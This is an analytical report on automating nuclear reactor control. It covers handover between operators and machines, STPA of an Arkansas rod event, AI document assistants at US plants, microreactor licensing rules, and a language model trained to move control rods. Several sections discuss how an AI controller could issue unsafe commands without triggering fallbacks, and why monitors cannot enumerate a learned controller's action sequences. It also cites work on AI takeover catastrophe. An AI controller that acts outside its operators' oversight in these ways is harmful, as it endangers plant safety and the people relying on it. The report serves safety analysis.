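Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025), of the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald, cite the Arkansas event in *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* to support a general rule. They define five levels of automation and argue that a plant should use the high levels only if control can pass between human and machine, in either direction, at acceptable risk.

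| Level | Who controls the process | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Human | Monitors, decides and acts |
| 2. Decision support | Human | Decides and acts with the help of alarms, displays and trends |
| 3. Shared control | Human and machine | Monitors the machine and overrides it when a defined fallback trigger appears |
| 4. Supervisory control | Machine | Supervises constantly, and steps in during an emergency or when the machine requests it |
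| 5. Full automation | Machine | Makes only high-level decisions, such as when to do maintenance |

Handover is a problem at levels 3 and 4, where the machine does the routine work and a human has to take over when it cannot handle a situation. There is no handover at levels 1 and 2, where the human always has control, or at level 5, where the machine keeps control and which Mascherona and colleagues rule out for nuclear plants. A fallback trigger is a condition that requires the human to take over, such as a fault in the automation or a reading outside the safety margin.

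Mascherona and colleagues write that shared control of hazardous processes such as the chain reaction "is yet to be seen". The Arkansas event contradicts this, because an automatic system was moving the control rods while operators kept the power to override it, an arrangement close to their own level 3. To support their claim that handovers are highly risky, they cite a paper by Seth Baum on "takeover catastrophe from large language models", which concerns AI seizing power from humanity rather than an operator taking back control of a rod. The Arkansas event is much better evidence for the claim.

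They define "acceptable" by the British legal test, which requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable. An owner must add a safeguard unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. A large risk can pass that test if reducing it is expensive enough, so they also expect the remaining risk to be tolerable against numerical targets. The handover at Arkansas would have failed the legal test, because looking at the rod station before starting the calibration would have taken only a few seconds.

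### Working the event through STPA

Mascherona and colleagues use Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed, to find out how a handover can fail. Older methods mostly trace the effects of a broken component. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which applies STPA to a medical robot, explains that the method also covers accidents in which all the components work correctly but interact unsafely. The Arkansas event fits that description, because the detectors, the controller and the rod drives all worked as designed.

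Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, divides the method into four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. Here the hazard is that the rods move when nobody intends to change the power.
2. Draw the control structure, with everyone and everything that gives commands or receives feedback. At Arkansas it includes the technician, the operator, the controller, the rods and the conversation between the two people.
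3. Take each control action and ask how it could be unsafe. Someone may fail to give it, give it when it is harmful, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe action, and from that, what would prevent it.

The following table applies the last two steps to the Arkansas event. An analyst could derive the remedies in it from the causes, but the commission's draft does not recommend them.

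| Control action | Unsafe form | Cause | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator switches the rod station to manual | Not given | The operator apparently believed that it was already in manual | Name the exact station, and have both people check its switch |
| Technician reduces the detector gain | Given while the rods are in automatic | The technician relied on the spoken answer | An interlock that blocks calibration until the rods are in manual |
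| Controller withdraws the rods | Given when no more power is needed | The calibration lowered the reading | Stop automatic rod movement when the detectors and the heat balance change differently |
| Operator stops the withdrawal | Not given in time | The crew had 38 seconds and did not expect the rods to move | An automatic limit on how long the rods can withdraw without confirmation |

The last remedy could have prevented the trip without anyone having to think quickly. At the average rate of rise, a five-second limit would have held the increase to 2 or 3 percentage points.

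The first remedy adds protection only if the second person looks at the evidence directly, as another event in the commission's draft illustrates. At the River Bend plant in 2008, an operator read out the wrong target position for the control rods and pulled six of them too far. A second operator was there to catch such mistakes but could not easily see the plan, which lay on the first operator's lap.

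An older analysis would probably have shown that the rods move out if a detector reads too low. It would have been less likely to show that a technician might cause the low reading deliberately, during routine work, while believing the rods were in manual. STPA draws attention to such beliefs. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, notes that accidents often occur when a controller's model of the process is wrong, and a human operator counts as a controller here.

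The commission took a different view of a 2003 event at the Callaway plant, described in the same notice. A reactor shut itself down during low-power operation, and the operators did not insert the control rods for almost two hours. Lawrence Criscione, an engineer at the commission, objected that the notice left out whether the operators had realised what was happening. The commission replied that the relevant information "is not what operators thought" but what they did and how the plant responded (Criscione, *Non-Concurrence Process*). That may be enough for a notice, but a designer who wants to prevent a similar event needs to know whether the crew misread the plant or understood it and chose to wait.

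STPA also has limits. The table is much easier to fill in after an event than before one, and the method does not give the probability of any row. *A Redundancy-Guided Approach for the Hazard Analysis of Digital Instrumentation and Control* (2020) notes that analysts do not usually build layers of redundancy into the control structure. At Arkansas, those layers limited the consequences to a day or so of lost production. Mascherona and colleagues would therefore add a probabilistic analysis where the owner needs numbers.

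Their own STPA covers seven general actions, such as the machine requesting a takeover or the human passing control back. They find that these actions can be unsafe, for example when the machine requests help too late or the human takes over without knowing the state of the plant. They recommend structured handover procedures, more training, better displays and measures against excessive trust in the AI. They don't say how long a handover may take or how often it may fail, so an engineer could not yet use the criterion to accept or reject a design.

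### Bainbridge's ironies and the time to take over

In "Ironies of automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. Taking over requires manual skill to steady the process and knowledge to work out what is wrong, both of which are hard to keep up without practice.

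Bainbridge cites measurements of process operators moving a plant to a new target. Experienced operators brought the output smoothly to its new level with few adjustments, while inexperienced ones made it swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has spent years watching an automatic system may have become inexperienced again. Operators are also likely to take over when something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

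Better automation makes the handover problem worse because operators get less practice at taking over. If six crews share the shifts at a plant and the automatic system needs a human once a month, each crew takes over about twice a year. If the system improves and needs help only once every two years, each crew takes over once in twelve years, and many operators will do it for the first time in a real emergency. Simulator training can fill the gap, but only for failures that the trainers know how to simulate. The Callaway crew had training just before their shutdown, but it did not cover operation below 10 per cent power, where they lost control of the reactor's temperature.

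How long a takeover needs is harder to establish, and timed measurements from process plants seem to be scarce. At Arkansas, 38 seconds was not enough for the crew to notice the rods moving, work out why and stop them, but this gives only a minimum for one event. The crew had no warning, and a crew expecting to take over might have been faster. A fault that was harder to understand would have taken longer.

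The time available depends on the process and on when the warning comes:

time available = (trip limit − current power) ÷ rate of rise

If the limit is 50 per cent and power rises by half a percentage point a second, a warning at 35 per cent leaves the crew 30 seconds to act, and a warning at 45 per cent leaves 10. The Arkansas crew would have been too late in either case. When a process moves too fast for people to respond, training cannot make a handover to them safe. The better fallback would then be an automatic return to a proven controller, and the crew could take over once the plant is steady.

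### What AI would change

The conditions that take a conventional control system out of full automatic operation can be listed. Bell's list includes a reactor trip, a disconnected generator and several stations in manual, and a crew can learn and rehearse each of them. A learned controller may request help because its inputs appear to differ from its training data or because an internal score has dropped. It could then request help in one situation but not in another that looks the same to an operator. The crew would have to work out why the AI had requested help as well as what the plant was doing.

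Sometimes the operator would get no request to take over. Mascherona and colleagues rely on fallback triggers, but a network can give a bad command when every reading is normal and no equipment has failed. The Arkansas event suggests how this would look from the control room. The controller had a valid signal and no fault to report, so the only trigger was the rising power, and by the time that was obvious, the reactor was close to tripping. An operator who sees a conventional controller moving the rods can at least work out the cause from a known rule. A learned controller offers no such rule, and some of its correct moves may also look strange, as the operators at Yokkaichi found.

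AI's speed adds to this. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies STPA to AI systems in general, describes badly timed actions as especially hard to correct because AI can act much faster than the people supervising it.

### An assumption that affects the handover

Mascherona and colleagues state that their paper "merely assumes that AI is in principle suitable" for the job. They list reasons to doubt this, including that such systems cannot adapt to unforeseen situations without retraining, but they leave the question to others. Their criterion is therefore at most a necessary condition, because a plant could have excellent handovers and still use an unsuitable controller.

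The two questions are also harder to separate than the paper implies, because the crew must take over more often when the AI is worse. Suppose a crew mishandles one takeover in 50. If it has to take over once a year, it will mishandle a takeover about once in 50 years. If it has to take over every month, it will mishandle one about every four years. Monthly takeovers would keep the crew in better practice, so its error rate might fall, but the rate would have to fall to one in 600 to offset the extra takeovers. An owner therefore cannot show that the handover risk is acceptable without evidence of how often the AI will fail.

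## AI assistants outside the loop and how their output gets in

US nuclear plants do not yet have to plan for handovers from an AI controller, because the AI they have adopted mostly searches documents. According to an October 2026 IEEE Spectrum article quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), power companies had been offered AI for nearly all of the country's 94 reactors that year and had accepted it for most of them. The article adds that the two main language-model products "don't go anywhere near power plant operations". The computers running the models are separate from plant operations, but the models' answers can end up in repair instructions, designs and operators' decisions.

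### What NIVA searches

One of the two products is NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant. The Californian company Atomic Canyon launched it on 18 August 2026, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026). The Nuclear Energy Institute, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations helped develop it.

World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* describes NIVA, a virtual assistant with two parts. The Knowledge Assistant answers plain-language questions from regulatory guides, industry standards and EPRI's technical reports. The Operating Experience Assistant searches reports of past events. A related product, Neutron, works inside a single plant and connects to that plant's procedures and maintenance history.

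The method behind such assistants is retrieval-augmented generation, which typically works as follows:

1. A retrieval model turns every passage in the library into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. When someone asks a question, the same model turns the question into numbers too.
3. The software scores each passage by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, and selects the passages with the highest scores.
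4. A language model writes an answer from those passages and cites the records they came from.

Suppose a model described each text with only two numbers, one for how much it concerns pumps and one for how much it concerns corrosion. A question about rusting pumps might be (0.7, 0.7). An event report on corroded pump controls, at (0.6, 0.8), would score 0.98, and a report on pump deliveries, at (0.9, 0.1), would score 0.70. The event report would rank higher even if it never used the word "rust". Real models use far more numbers. Atomic Canyon trained its retrieval models on 53 million pages of NRC documents.

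The answer can be wrong because the language model misstates a passage or because the search misses an important one. An engineer can catch a misstatement by opening the cited record and comparing, but checking the citations won't reveal a missed passage, because every citation may be correct while the most relevant event report is absent.

Constellation Energy, which runs 21 reactors at 12 plants, took part in a six-month pilot. NIVA is now available to plants that belong to the industry bodies, but they may not all use it. IEEE Spectrum's "most" refers to AI tools in general, including those from Nuclearn, a competitor with more than 65 American partners.

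Atomic Canyon's first customer was the Diablo Canyon plant in California, whose staff spent about 15,000 hours a year searching databases, records and procedures. In The Markup's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is being used at a nuclear power plant* (2025), Zawalick, an executive at the plant's owner, calls Atomic Canyon's tool a "copilot" and says it is not a "decision-maker". Trey Lauderdale, Atomic Canyon's chief executive, said there was "no way in hell" he wanted AI running his nuclear plant "right now". By October 2026, he did not expect AI to make operating decisions in the long term either, according to IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026).

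Neither Atomic Canyon nor its partners seem to have published an accuracy figure for NIVA. Nuclear Engineering International reports that field testing at Diablo Canyon proved the AI could work without dangerous errors or hallucinations, but it doesn't give the number of questions tested or mistakes made. *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026), a set of EPRI slides, labels every screenshot of the system "unverified output". Atomic Canyon considers existing AI tests insufficient for nuclear work and has agreed to develop better ones with Idaho National Laboratory (ANS's *Atomic Canyon partners with INL on AI benchmarks*).

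Even a low error rate would produce a fair number of mistakes. If an average search at Diablo Canyon took 15 minutes, 15,000 hours a year would amount to 60,000 searches. An assistant that got one in 100 wrong would give 600 wrong answers a year. If the staff caught nine in ten, 60 would remain, most of them probably harmless.

### Machine learning in maintenance

Plants have used machine learning for much longer in condition-based maintenance, which means servicing equipment when measurements show wear instead of on fixed dates. Bye traces this work at Halden to the 1990s, when researchers used "neuro-fuzzy" systems to check sensor signals and calibrate instruments. More recently, the owner of the Comanche Peak plant in Texas tried wireless monitoring and predictive analytics to reduce unplanned repairs. *Nuclear's Comeback Needs A Two-Way Power Exchange With AI*, an article by the consultancy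 Verdantix, presents the trial as a benefit to the plant but gives no results.

A system of this kind might learn how a healthy pump vibrates at different speeds and loads, then subtract the expected vibration from the measured one. Any excess is a sign of wear. Suppose the excess is 0.5 millimetres a second and growing by 0.1 a month, and engineers want to replace the bearing before it reaches 2.0. At that rate they have 15 months, so they can wait for a refuelling outage in nine. If the true growth is 0.2 a month, the excess will reach the limit in seven and a half months, while the plant is still running. The model has no connection to the pump, but engineers who relied on its forecast would have left a failing bearing in place.

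### Why the requirements are lighter

Off-line users have more time to check, as Bye notes, and plants also have checks of their own between an engineer's answer and the equipment. Someone reviews a repair instruction before technicians use it, and they test the equipment afterwards. If these steps are independent,

chance of a hidden fault = chance the instruction is wrong × chance the review misses it × chance the test misses it

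If an AI assistant makes an error in one instruction in 100, and a review and a test each independently miss one error in ten, one instruction in 10,000 would leave a hidden fault. The assistant therefore doesn't need to be nearly as reliable as a trip system. But the steps may not stay independent. If the reviewer checks the instruction by asking the same assistant, the review may miss nearly every error the assistant made, and the rate of hidden faults would rise to almost one in 1,000.

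People who use AI off-line can also be short of time. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *How Applied AI is Extending Nuclear Plant Operations and Capacity* (2026) describes a team using AI while reviewing critical-path inspection data at two in the morning during an outage. The critical path is the chain of jobs that determines when the plant can restart, and each hour of delay could cost a large plant about $50,000 in lost production. The team could be under considerable pressure to accept the AI's answer.

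Bye sees no regulatory concern in using language models to search operating experience, because the results only add to what engineers know. This holds if engineers still do the searches they would have done without these tools. But the tools' main selling point is that they replace those searches, so engineers may miss an event report that they would have found by hand.

### Wrong instructions and hidden faults

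The nuclear industry has long experience with written instructions that were wrong or incomplete. None of the following cases involved AI, but an AI assistant could make the same kinds of errors.

In 1988, the second reactor at the Hatch plant in Georgia scrammed during a test because the procedure was missing a step. According to the plant's report to the NRC, the procedure called for technicians to remove a scram bypass but omitted the step of resetting the turbine trip first. An AI assistant could cause the same problem by leaving one step out of its summary of a long procedure.

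An instruction can also be correct but written for different equipment. In a 2007 event report to the NRC, a plant described a cleaning method that was inadequate for the type of valve in a drain line. The event put an emergency cooling system out of service. If an assistant retrieved the correct method for a similar valve, its citation would be genuine, and the reader would have to notice that it was for the wrong valve.

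A shutdown and a loss of equipment revealed those two errors, but other faults stay hidden until the plant needs the affected equipment. At Hatch, workers twice failed to remove all the water from an emergency pump's lubricating oil. The remaining water corroded the controls of the turbine that drives the pump, and the pump became unavailable, according to NRC's *Hatch 2 3Q/2008 Plant Inspection Findings* (2008).

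Another 1988 event at the same reactor involved both a missing instruction and a hidden fault. Operators were filling a pump with water when an air bubble got into the system and stopped the pumps that feed the reactor. The water level fell, the reactor scrammed, and two emergency pumps received a signal to start. One failed to speed up because a limit switch on a valve had already failed. The NRC later estimated the chance of core damage in those circumstances at one in 50,000. In its report to the NRC, the plant said it would add the missing instructions for filling and venting the pump.

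Risk analysts call mistakes that people make before an accident, such as leaving a valve in the wrong position after maintenance, type A failures. Their models already include these failures, so they have a place to account for an AI assistant's effects. But analysts lack failure rates for work done with an assistant, and the old rates may not apply if the assistant changes how people write and check instructions.

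### Assumptions in a new design

An AI error during design can affect every plant built to that design. NuScale, an American developer of small reactors, is introducing Nuclearn's assistant for engineering and licensing work and expects it to cut search times by up to 80 per cent (Nuclear Engineering International, 2026). Bye suspects that hidden failures may become more important, partly because designers will use AI with assumptions that turn out to be false.

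Suppose an engineer asks an AI assistant for the highest cooling water temperature at a site, and it returns 30°C with a link to a real report about another site. The engineer chooses a heat exchanger whose hot side will be at 45°C. The heat it removes is roughly proportional to the temperature difference, which the engineer calculates as 15 degrees. If the water at the engineer's site reaches 33°C, the difference is 12 degrees, and the heat exchanger removes about 20 per cent less heat than planned.

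Redundancy wouldn't help, because the back-up heat exchangers would use the same warm water and be based on the same wrong figure. An ordinary test in spring wouldn't reveal the problem either, because it would appear on the hottest days of the year. The operators would have to deal with it then.

### From searching to troubleshooting

An assistant can also affect the plant through people who act on its output. Atomic Canyon is developing the Troubleshooting Assistant, the third part of NIVA, and plans a pilot for late 2026. Nuclear Engineering International describes it as a move from finding documents to "actively diagnosing physical equipment issues". The assistant would suggest which components might have failed and guide plant operators step by step through complex problems, with citations for staff to check before they take any physical action.

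A maintenance engineer who uses an AI assistant to plan next month's repair is using it off-line. If the crew on shift uses the same software while the feedwater flow is swinging, it is giving control-room advice, and the crew may have only minutes to check its citations. The crew could follow Lauderdale's rule that machines should not make operating decisions and still act on a wrong diagnosis from the assistant.

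A plant may not notice this change, because nobody has to install or connect anything. At Southern Nuclear, employees have built their own AI agents for maintenance, operations and performance reviews, with thousands of documented uses (Burkett 2025, in *AI at work*). When staff can create tools so easily, a check at purchase will not show how they are using AI a year later. The owner would need rules about who may consult an assistant during a disturbance, and records of when people did so.

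### The 2008 shutdown at Hatch

The most direct route is a data connection. On 7 March 2008 an engineer installed a software update on a computer in the business network at Hatch, and the plant's second reactor shut down for 48 hours. The Washington Post (2008), citing a report to the NRC, gave this sequence:

1. The computer collected chemical and diagnostic data from one of the plant's main control systems. The purpose of the update was to synchronise the data on the two systems.
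2. The computer restarted after the update and reset the data on the control system.
3. Safety systems interpreted the missing data as a fall in the reservoirs of cooling water.
4. The reactor shut down.

The details depend on the newspaper's account. The NRC's inspection findings for the reactor cover that month but do not mention the shutdown. *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes a related event in 2006, when excessive traffic on a nuclear plant's control network made two circulation pumps fail and operators had to shut the reactor down by hand. That network belonged to the control system, so the event is weaker evidence about office computers, but it shows that data can disable equipment without containing a harmful command.

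The Hatch computer monitored data, sat on the business network and had no role in running the reactor, but it could still change data on the control system because synchronisation worked in both directions. A one-way data diode, like those at PUR-1 and in the BWRX-300 design, would have let the readings out and blocked the reset.

The missing data caused an immediate shutdown, which revealed the fault. A plausible wrong value, which language models are prone to produce, could have been worse. If software had written a tank level of 6 metres when the true level was 4, the safety systems might not have acted, and operators could have relied on water that wasn't there.

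Bye says nuclear plants have no direct link between administrative and live systems, though a weak link may exist. The Hatch plant had such a link in 2008. American plants now have stronger protections, which also cover the USB sticks and maintenance laptops that people could carry past a network barrier. Atomic Canyon plans to use part of its new funding to connect NIVA to different plant owners' isolated networks. Those connections are for documents and should stay harmless as long as the software can read from plant systems but not write to them.

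### Following the output

Hatch suggests judging a tool by where its output ends up instead of where it is installed. An engineer would follow each output from the tool to the plant, noting who or what acts on it and which independent check could stop an error on the way. The table applies this method to four tools that run outside the control room.

| Tool | Where its output ends up | Last check before it affects the plant | How to treat it |
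|---|---|---|---|
| Document assistant used to plan a repair | A work instruction | A reviewer, then a test of the repaired equipment | Off-line use, provided that the reviewer does not rely on the same assistant |
| The same assistant used during a disturbance | An operator's decision | Whatever the crew can verify in the time available | Control-room advice |
| Model that calculates correction factors for neutron detectors | The readings that trip the reactor | The people who load the factors | Part of the protection system's safety case |
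| Cyber-security AI that can block suspicious traffic | Any data link it is able to cut | Possibly none | Like the equipment that depends on those links |

Almost everything at a nuclear plant affects the reactor eventually, so a strict version of this test would classify even a spelling checker as safety equipment. The independent checks keep it practical. If a routine test would reveal any error in a repair before the plant relied on the equipment, the owner can base the safety argument on that test rather than on the assistant. The argument relies heavily on the assistant if the only safeguard is a tired engineer who is supposed to open the citations.

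The troubleshooting pilot could collect the missing evidence. Atomic Canyon could give the assistant past faults whose causes are known, remove the key report from the library in some cases, and count how often engineers still reach the right diagnosis. It could also record when each question was asked and the user's job. If many questions came from the control room while alarms were active, the plants would know that their search tool had become part of the operator loop.

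## Plants meant to run without an operator at the controls

Some reactor designers want to run plants without a control room crew on site. They would move the operators to another site, have one person supervise many reactors, or leave the plant to run by itself. Most of these designers are developing microreactors, which produce up to a few tens of megawatts of electricity, compared with about 1,000 for a large plant.

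### Why a small reactor can't afford a full crew

Apte (2026) explains in *Working to automate nuclear plant operations* that microreactors scattered across remote areas cannot justify a large staff the way a large plant can, because a large plant runs at full power and sells a lot of electricity.

Operators add far more to the cost of electricity from a small reactor than from a large one. Under the NRC's long-standing rules, a plant with one running reactor normally needs two licensed operators and two senior operators on every shift. Covering one post around the clock takes about five people, so the plant needs about 20. If each costs $200,000 a year, the total is $4 million. That adds about 50 cents to the cost of each megawatt-hour from a 1,000-megawatt plant. At a 5-megawatt reactor it adds about $100, twice the $50 a megawatt-hour might sell for. If one crew could run ten such reactors,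 the added cost would fall to about $10 per megawatt-hour.

A plant can save this money through remote operation, where a person makes the decisions from another site, or through autonomous operation, where software makes them. The July test at PUR-1 combined the two for one weak rod, with operators still at the reactor.

### What American rules required in late 2026

The NRC's older rules require a licensed operator at the controls whenever a power reactor is running. The commission examines and licenses each operator.

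Part 53, a newer set of rules, gives owners of advanced reactors another option. NRC (2026) calls it the first new reactor licensing framework in decades, and it took effect on 29 April 2026, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute (2026). The law firm Perkins Coie describes a new category called "self-reliant-mitigation facilities". To qualify, an owner must show that the plant meets its safety criteria without relying on any human action to limit an accident. The plant may then use "generally licensed" operators, whom the commission does not have to license individually because a general licence covers everyone who meets the rule's conditions. The plant still has operators, but the owner does more of the work of qualifying them.

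NRC's *Proposed Part 57* would go further for microreactors, letting applicants include remote or autonomous operation in their designs and adjusting staffing rules to match the operators' smaller role. One licensed operator might oversee a whole fleet, according to POWER Magazine. The commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the proposal was meant for reactors of 100 megawatts or less, although its text does not set that limit (American Nuclear Society's *NRC introduces microreactor regulatory framework*). Plants that depend on their operators would remain a separate group with individually licensed staff, judging by the section headings in NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors with Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026). The commission asked for comments specifically on remote and autonomous operation, with a deadline of 15 June (Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New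 Licensing Framework for Microreactors*).

Part 57 has no effect until the commission finalises it, which Canary Media expected within a few months of the spring announcement (*Top US nuclear regulator is rewriting its rules*). It was almost certainly still a proposal in late October, because on 22 October the commission finalised a different rule and called it the first major change to its reactor regulations under the executive order that also prompted Part 57 (*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026)). More changes may follow, since the commission proposed a separate licensing overhaul in July (Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*).

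The October rule lets applicants support a commercial licence application with test data from demonstration reactors run by the Departments of Energy and War. A developer could presumably include the record of an automatic controller, but would have to identify any differences from the demonstration reactor in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. If the controller is a learned one, a new version of its network ought to count as such a difference.

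Part 53's test for self-reliant plants covers what limits an accident after it starts. A plant with a controller that causes accidents could still pass, so permission to rely less on people doesn't show that the software can replace them.

### A language model that moves control rods

*Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* describes a language model that chooses how to move a reactor's control rods. The team used SmolLM2-360M, which has 360 million parameters, far fewer than a typical chatbot. The model treats a control command as a short text made of numbers.

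The simulated reactor has two banks of control rods. A command gives each bank a position from 0 to 180 steps, a starting time and a speed, which makes six numbers. The team generated up to 100,000 examples with KOMODO, a simulator of pressurised water reactors, then trained the model in two phases:

1. The model learned to produce the six rod numbers without any information about power. This taught it what a valid command looks like.
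2. The team added the starting power and the target power, and trained a small set of extra weights to connect them with the right command.

The first phase was essential, as a model that skipped it reached the target in only 0.3 per cent of tests. Training the full model took six hours on one consumer graphics card.

In each test, the model received a target power and issued one command. The simulator carried out the command and calculated the final power. The team ran 2,000 tests for each model, with power changes of up to 50 per cent. In a later experiment, it retrained the model on two sets of starting positions, the usual set and one with the two banks' positions swapped.

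| Model | Within 1% of target | Within 5% | Off by more than 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples | 6.0% | 36.9% | 38.6% |
| 10,000 examples | 26.2% | 83.9% | 4.5% |
| 100,000 examples | 92.0% | 97.4% | None |
| Retrained model, usual starting positions | 67.3% | 99.6% | 0.1% |
| Retrained model, swapped starting positions | 58.4% | 90.3% | 1.8% |

More data helped. With 100,000 examples, nearly all the model's remaining failures came from commands that moved both banks at once, which succeeded in only 23 of 75 attempts. But large errors returned when the rods started from the swapped positions, even though half of the retrained model's examples started there. The worst attempt missed the target by 21.2 per cent.

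The team calls these tests "closed-loop" because the simulator carries out each command and determines whether it worked. But the tests have no feedback in the sense used for the tank controller, since the model receives no data on the resulting power change and cannot correct its command. The task is harder without this feedback, which lets a PID loop fix a small error a second later, but easier because the tests include no faulty sensors, worn equipment or unexpected disturbances.

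The comparison with conventional control has the same limitation, because neither of the two rules tested could use feedback. A simple proportional rule reached the target within 5 per cent in 40.7 per cent of tests, and a version with six separately tuned settings did so in 75.8 per cent. These figures are weak evidence of how the model would compare with an ordinary PID loop. The team acknowledges that the results do not show an advantage over modern classical control.

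### Whether its safety claims follow

The team claims that the model performs well on the tested task and is reliable across the simulated conditions. It does not claim that the model is safe to use in a plant, which it says would also require fault tolerance, formal verification and fallback systems. This caution is justified, but the team is less cautious elsewhere. It describes the improvement over the simple proportional rule as "structural elimination of tail risk", meaning that large errors have disappeared.

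The test results can't support that. By the rule applied earlier to shutdown tests, 2,000 runs without a large error rule out only error rates above about one in 670, with 95 per cent confidence. A reactor that changed power twice a day could still have one large error a year, while GE Hitachi's target is one controller failure in 100 years. The paper also gives the worst error of the 100,000-example model as under 2 per cent, which conflicts with its finding that 53 of the 2,000 runs missed the target by more than 5 per cent.

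The team also claims that the model discovered a reliable strategy by itself. It moved only the second bank in 76 per cent of tests, although such commands made up 30 per cent of its training examples. But the model trained on only 1,000 examples moved that bank alone in 78 per cent of tests and missed the target in most of them, so the preference appeared before the reliability that was supposed to explain it. The retrained model provides better evidence that the preference is linked to the physics. When the banks swapped positions, it moved the first bank alone more than twice as often, and that bank was then in the region where small movements have the largest effect.

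For the near term, the team proposes a much more modest use than an unattended reactor. The model would suggest several commands, a digital twin would test them, and an operator or a supervisory system would approve one. A conventional filter could also reject malformed output, a risk with language models. In one extension of the experiment, 52 per cent of outputs were not valid commands until the team changed the training method.

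### Automation whose decisions engineers can list

Lauren Fortier, a doctoral student at MIT and a former nuclear operator in the US Navy, is working on autonomous operation with Idaho National Laboratory. According to Apte, she aims to build one central supervisory system instead of many linked parts. Fortier built an earlier version for her master's degree and tried it on a simulator. MIT lists finite-state automata among the project's subjects.

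A finite-state automaton is a list of states a system can be in, a list of events, and a rule that gives the next state for each combination of state and event. The following invented example could supervise a microreactor. Each entry gives the next state.

| Current state | More power requested | Two sensors disagree | Remote link lost | Safety limit crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | Starting up, if all checks pass | Shut down | Shut down | Shut down |
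| Starting up | Starting up | Shut down | Shut down | Shut down |
| Running | Running | Low power | Low power | Shut down |
| Low power | Running, if the fault has cleared | Low power | Low power | Shut down |

The next state depends only on the current state and the latest event, so the table's 16 entries cover every sequence of events, including the million or so possible sequences of ten. Engineers can confirm from the table that crossing a safety limit always leads to shutdown, and that the reactor can never go from shut down to running without passing through start-up. Nobody can check a network this way if its response depends on a long history of readings.

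With this method, the number of states grows quickly. Twenty pieces of equipment that can each be working or failed have about a million combinations, so a real design would need to group them or split the automaton into parts. The "running" state also covers many temperatures and power levels, so engineers still need ordinary controllers and physical analysis to show that the plant is safe throughout that state. If an event isn't on the list, the automaton has no suitable response unless its designers have added a default, such as shutting down.

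Apte describes how hard it is to adapt operations that were meant for people. A procedure might have the operator wait until a temperature is stable, but an automaton needs an exact condition, such as a change of less than 1°C in five minutes. The designers have to find every such inexact instruction.

An automaton could also supervise a learned controller. Its table might let the AI adjust power only in the "Running" state and within fixed limits, and return control to a conventional loop in every other state. Engineers could then list every circumstance in which the AI may act, though not its reasons for each action.

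### The Chinese plan and Microsoft's commitment

At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented a more ambitious idea that would use AI throughout the life of an accelerator-driven reactor system called ADANES, from design to maintenance. *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?* (Zaremba, 2026) quotes a China Daily report that lists five layers: shared data, models of the plant's physics, control of the physical system, coordination of AI agents, and "continuous evolution".

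The reactor itself would have an unusual safety advantage. The core of an accelerator-driven reactor cannot sustain a chain reaction alone. A particle beam strikes a target and releases neutrons, and the core multiplies them:

total neutrons per beam neutron = 1 / (1 − k)

Here k is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. At k = 0.97, each neutron from the beam leads to a total of about 33 neutrons. If a control error raised k to 0.98, the total would rise to 50 and the power would increase by half, then level off. Switching off the beam stops the chain reaction almost at once, although the decay heat remains.

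Zaremba's article describes a plan and reports no test of the AI on a reactor or a simulator. China intends to build a national "engineering verification platform" for the system, so the evidence is presumably still to come. The control layer would put AI in the process control loop. If "continuous evolution" means the models keep learning while the plant runs, NCC Group's objection to continued learning would also apply.

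In the same month, Microsoft committed $60 million to a partnership with the US Department of Energy that includes work on AI to automate reactor control and reduce licensing paperwork at the national laboratories (Larson, 2026, *Microsoft’s $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center*).

### The case for leaving the plant alone

Bye accepts in principle that AI could run a plant without an operator if the worst possible outcome is acceptable. His examples are reactors in space and an underground plant in a remote place.

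Small reactors on Earth can limit the worst outcome through passive safety features, which work without power, pumps or human action. For example, gravity can drop the control rods, and heat can escape through the reactor vessel's walls. Small size also helps a great deal because there is less decay heat to remove. A reactor that generates 5 megawatts of electricity produces about 15 megawatts of heat, so its decay heat just after shutdown is about 900 kilowatts, a two-hundredth of a large plant's.

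Suppose the core and the structures around it weigh 20 tonnes and need 1 kilojoule to warm each kilogram by 1°C. If no heat could escape, they would initially warm by 2.7°C a minute, and at that rate would take nearly two hours to warm by 300°C. In practice, the decay heat falls quickly. If the vessel's walls could shed 250 kilowatts to the outside air, the temperature would stop rising within about an hour without operator action.

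This extends the argument for bounded setpoints to a whole plant, and it is strong for the same reason, which is that nobody has to predict what the AI will do. Passive safety also makes a slow response from a distant operator much less dangerous.

### The case against

NCC Group considers it unlikely that anyone could identify every action or sequence of actions open to a fully autonomous AI, let alone determine which are safe. If a controller can raise, lower or leave alone each of five settings, it has 243 possible actions at each step and about 7 × 10²³ possible sequences over ten steps. A large number of sequences is not a problem when a short table of rules covers them all, as with the finite-state automaton, but a trained network has no such table.

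A monitor therefore cannot check a planned sequence against a list of safe ones and can only respond once the plant enters an unsafe state. That may be enough if the plant changes slowly and the damage is reversible, but it is too late if a sudden power rise has already damaged the fuel.

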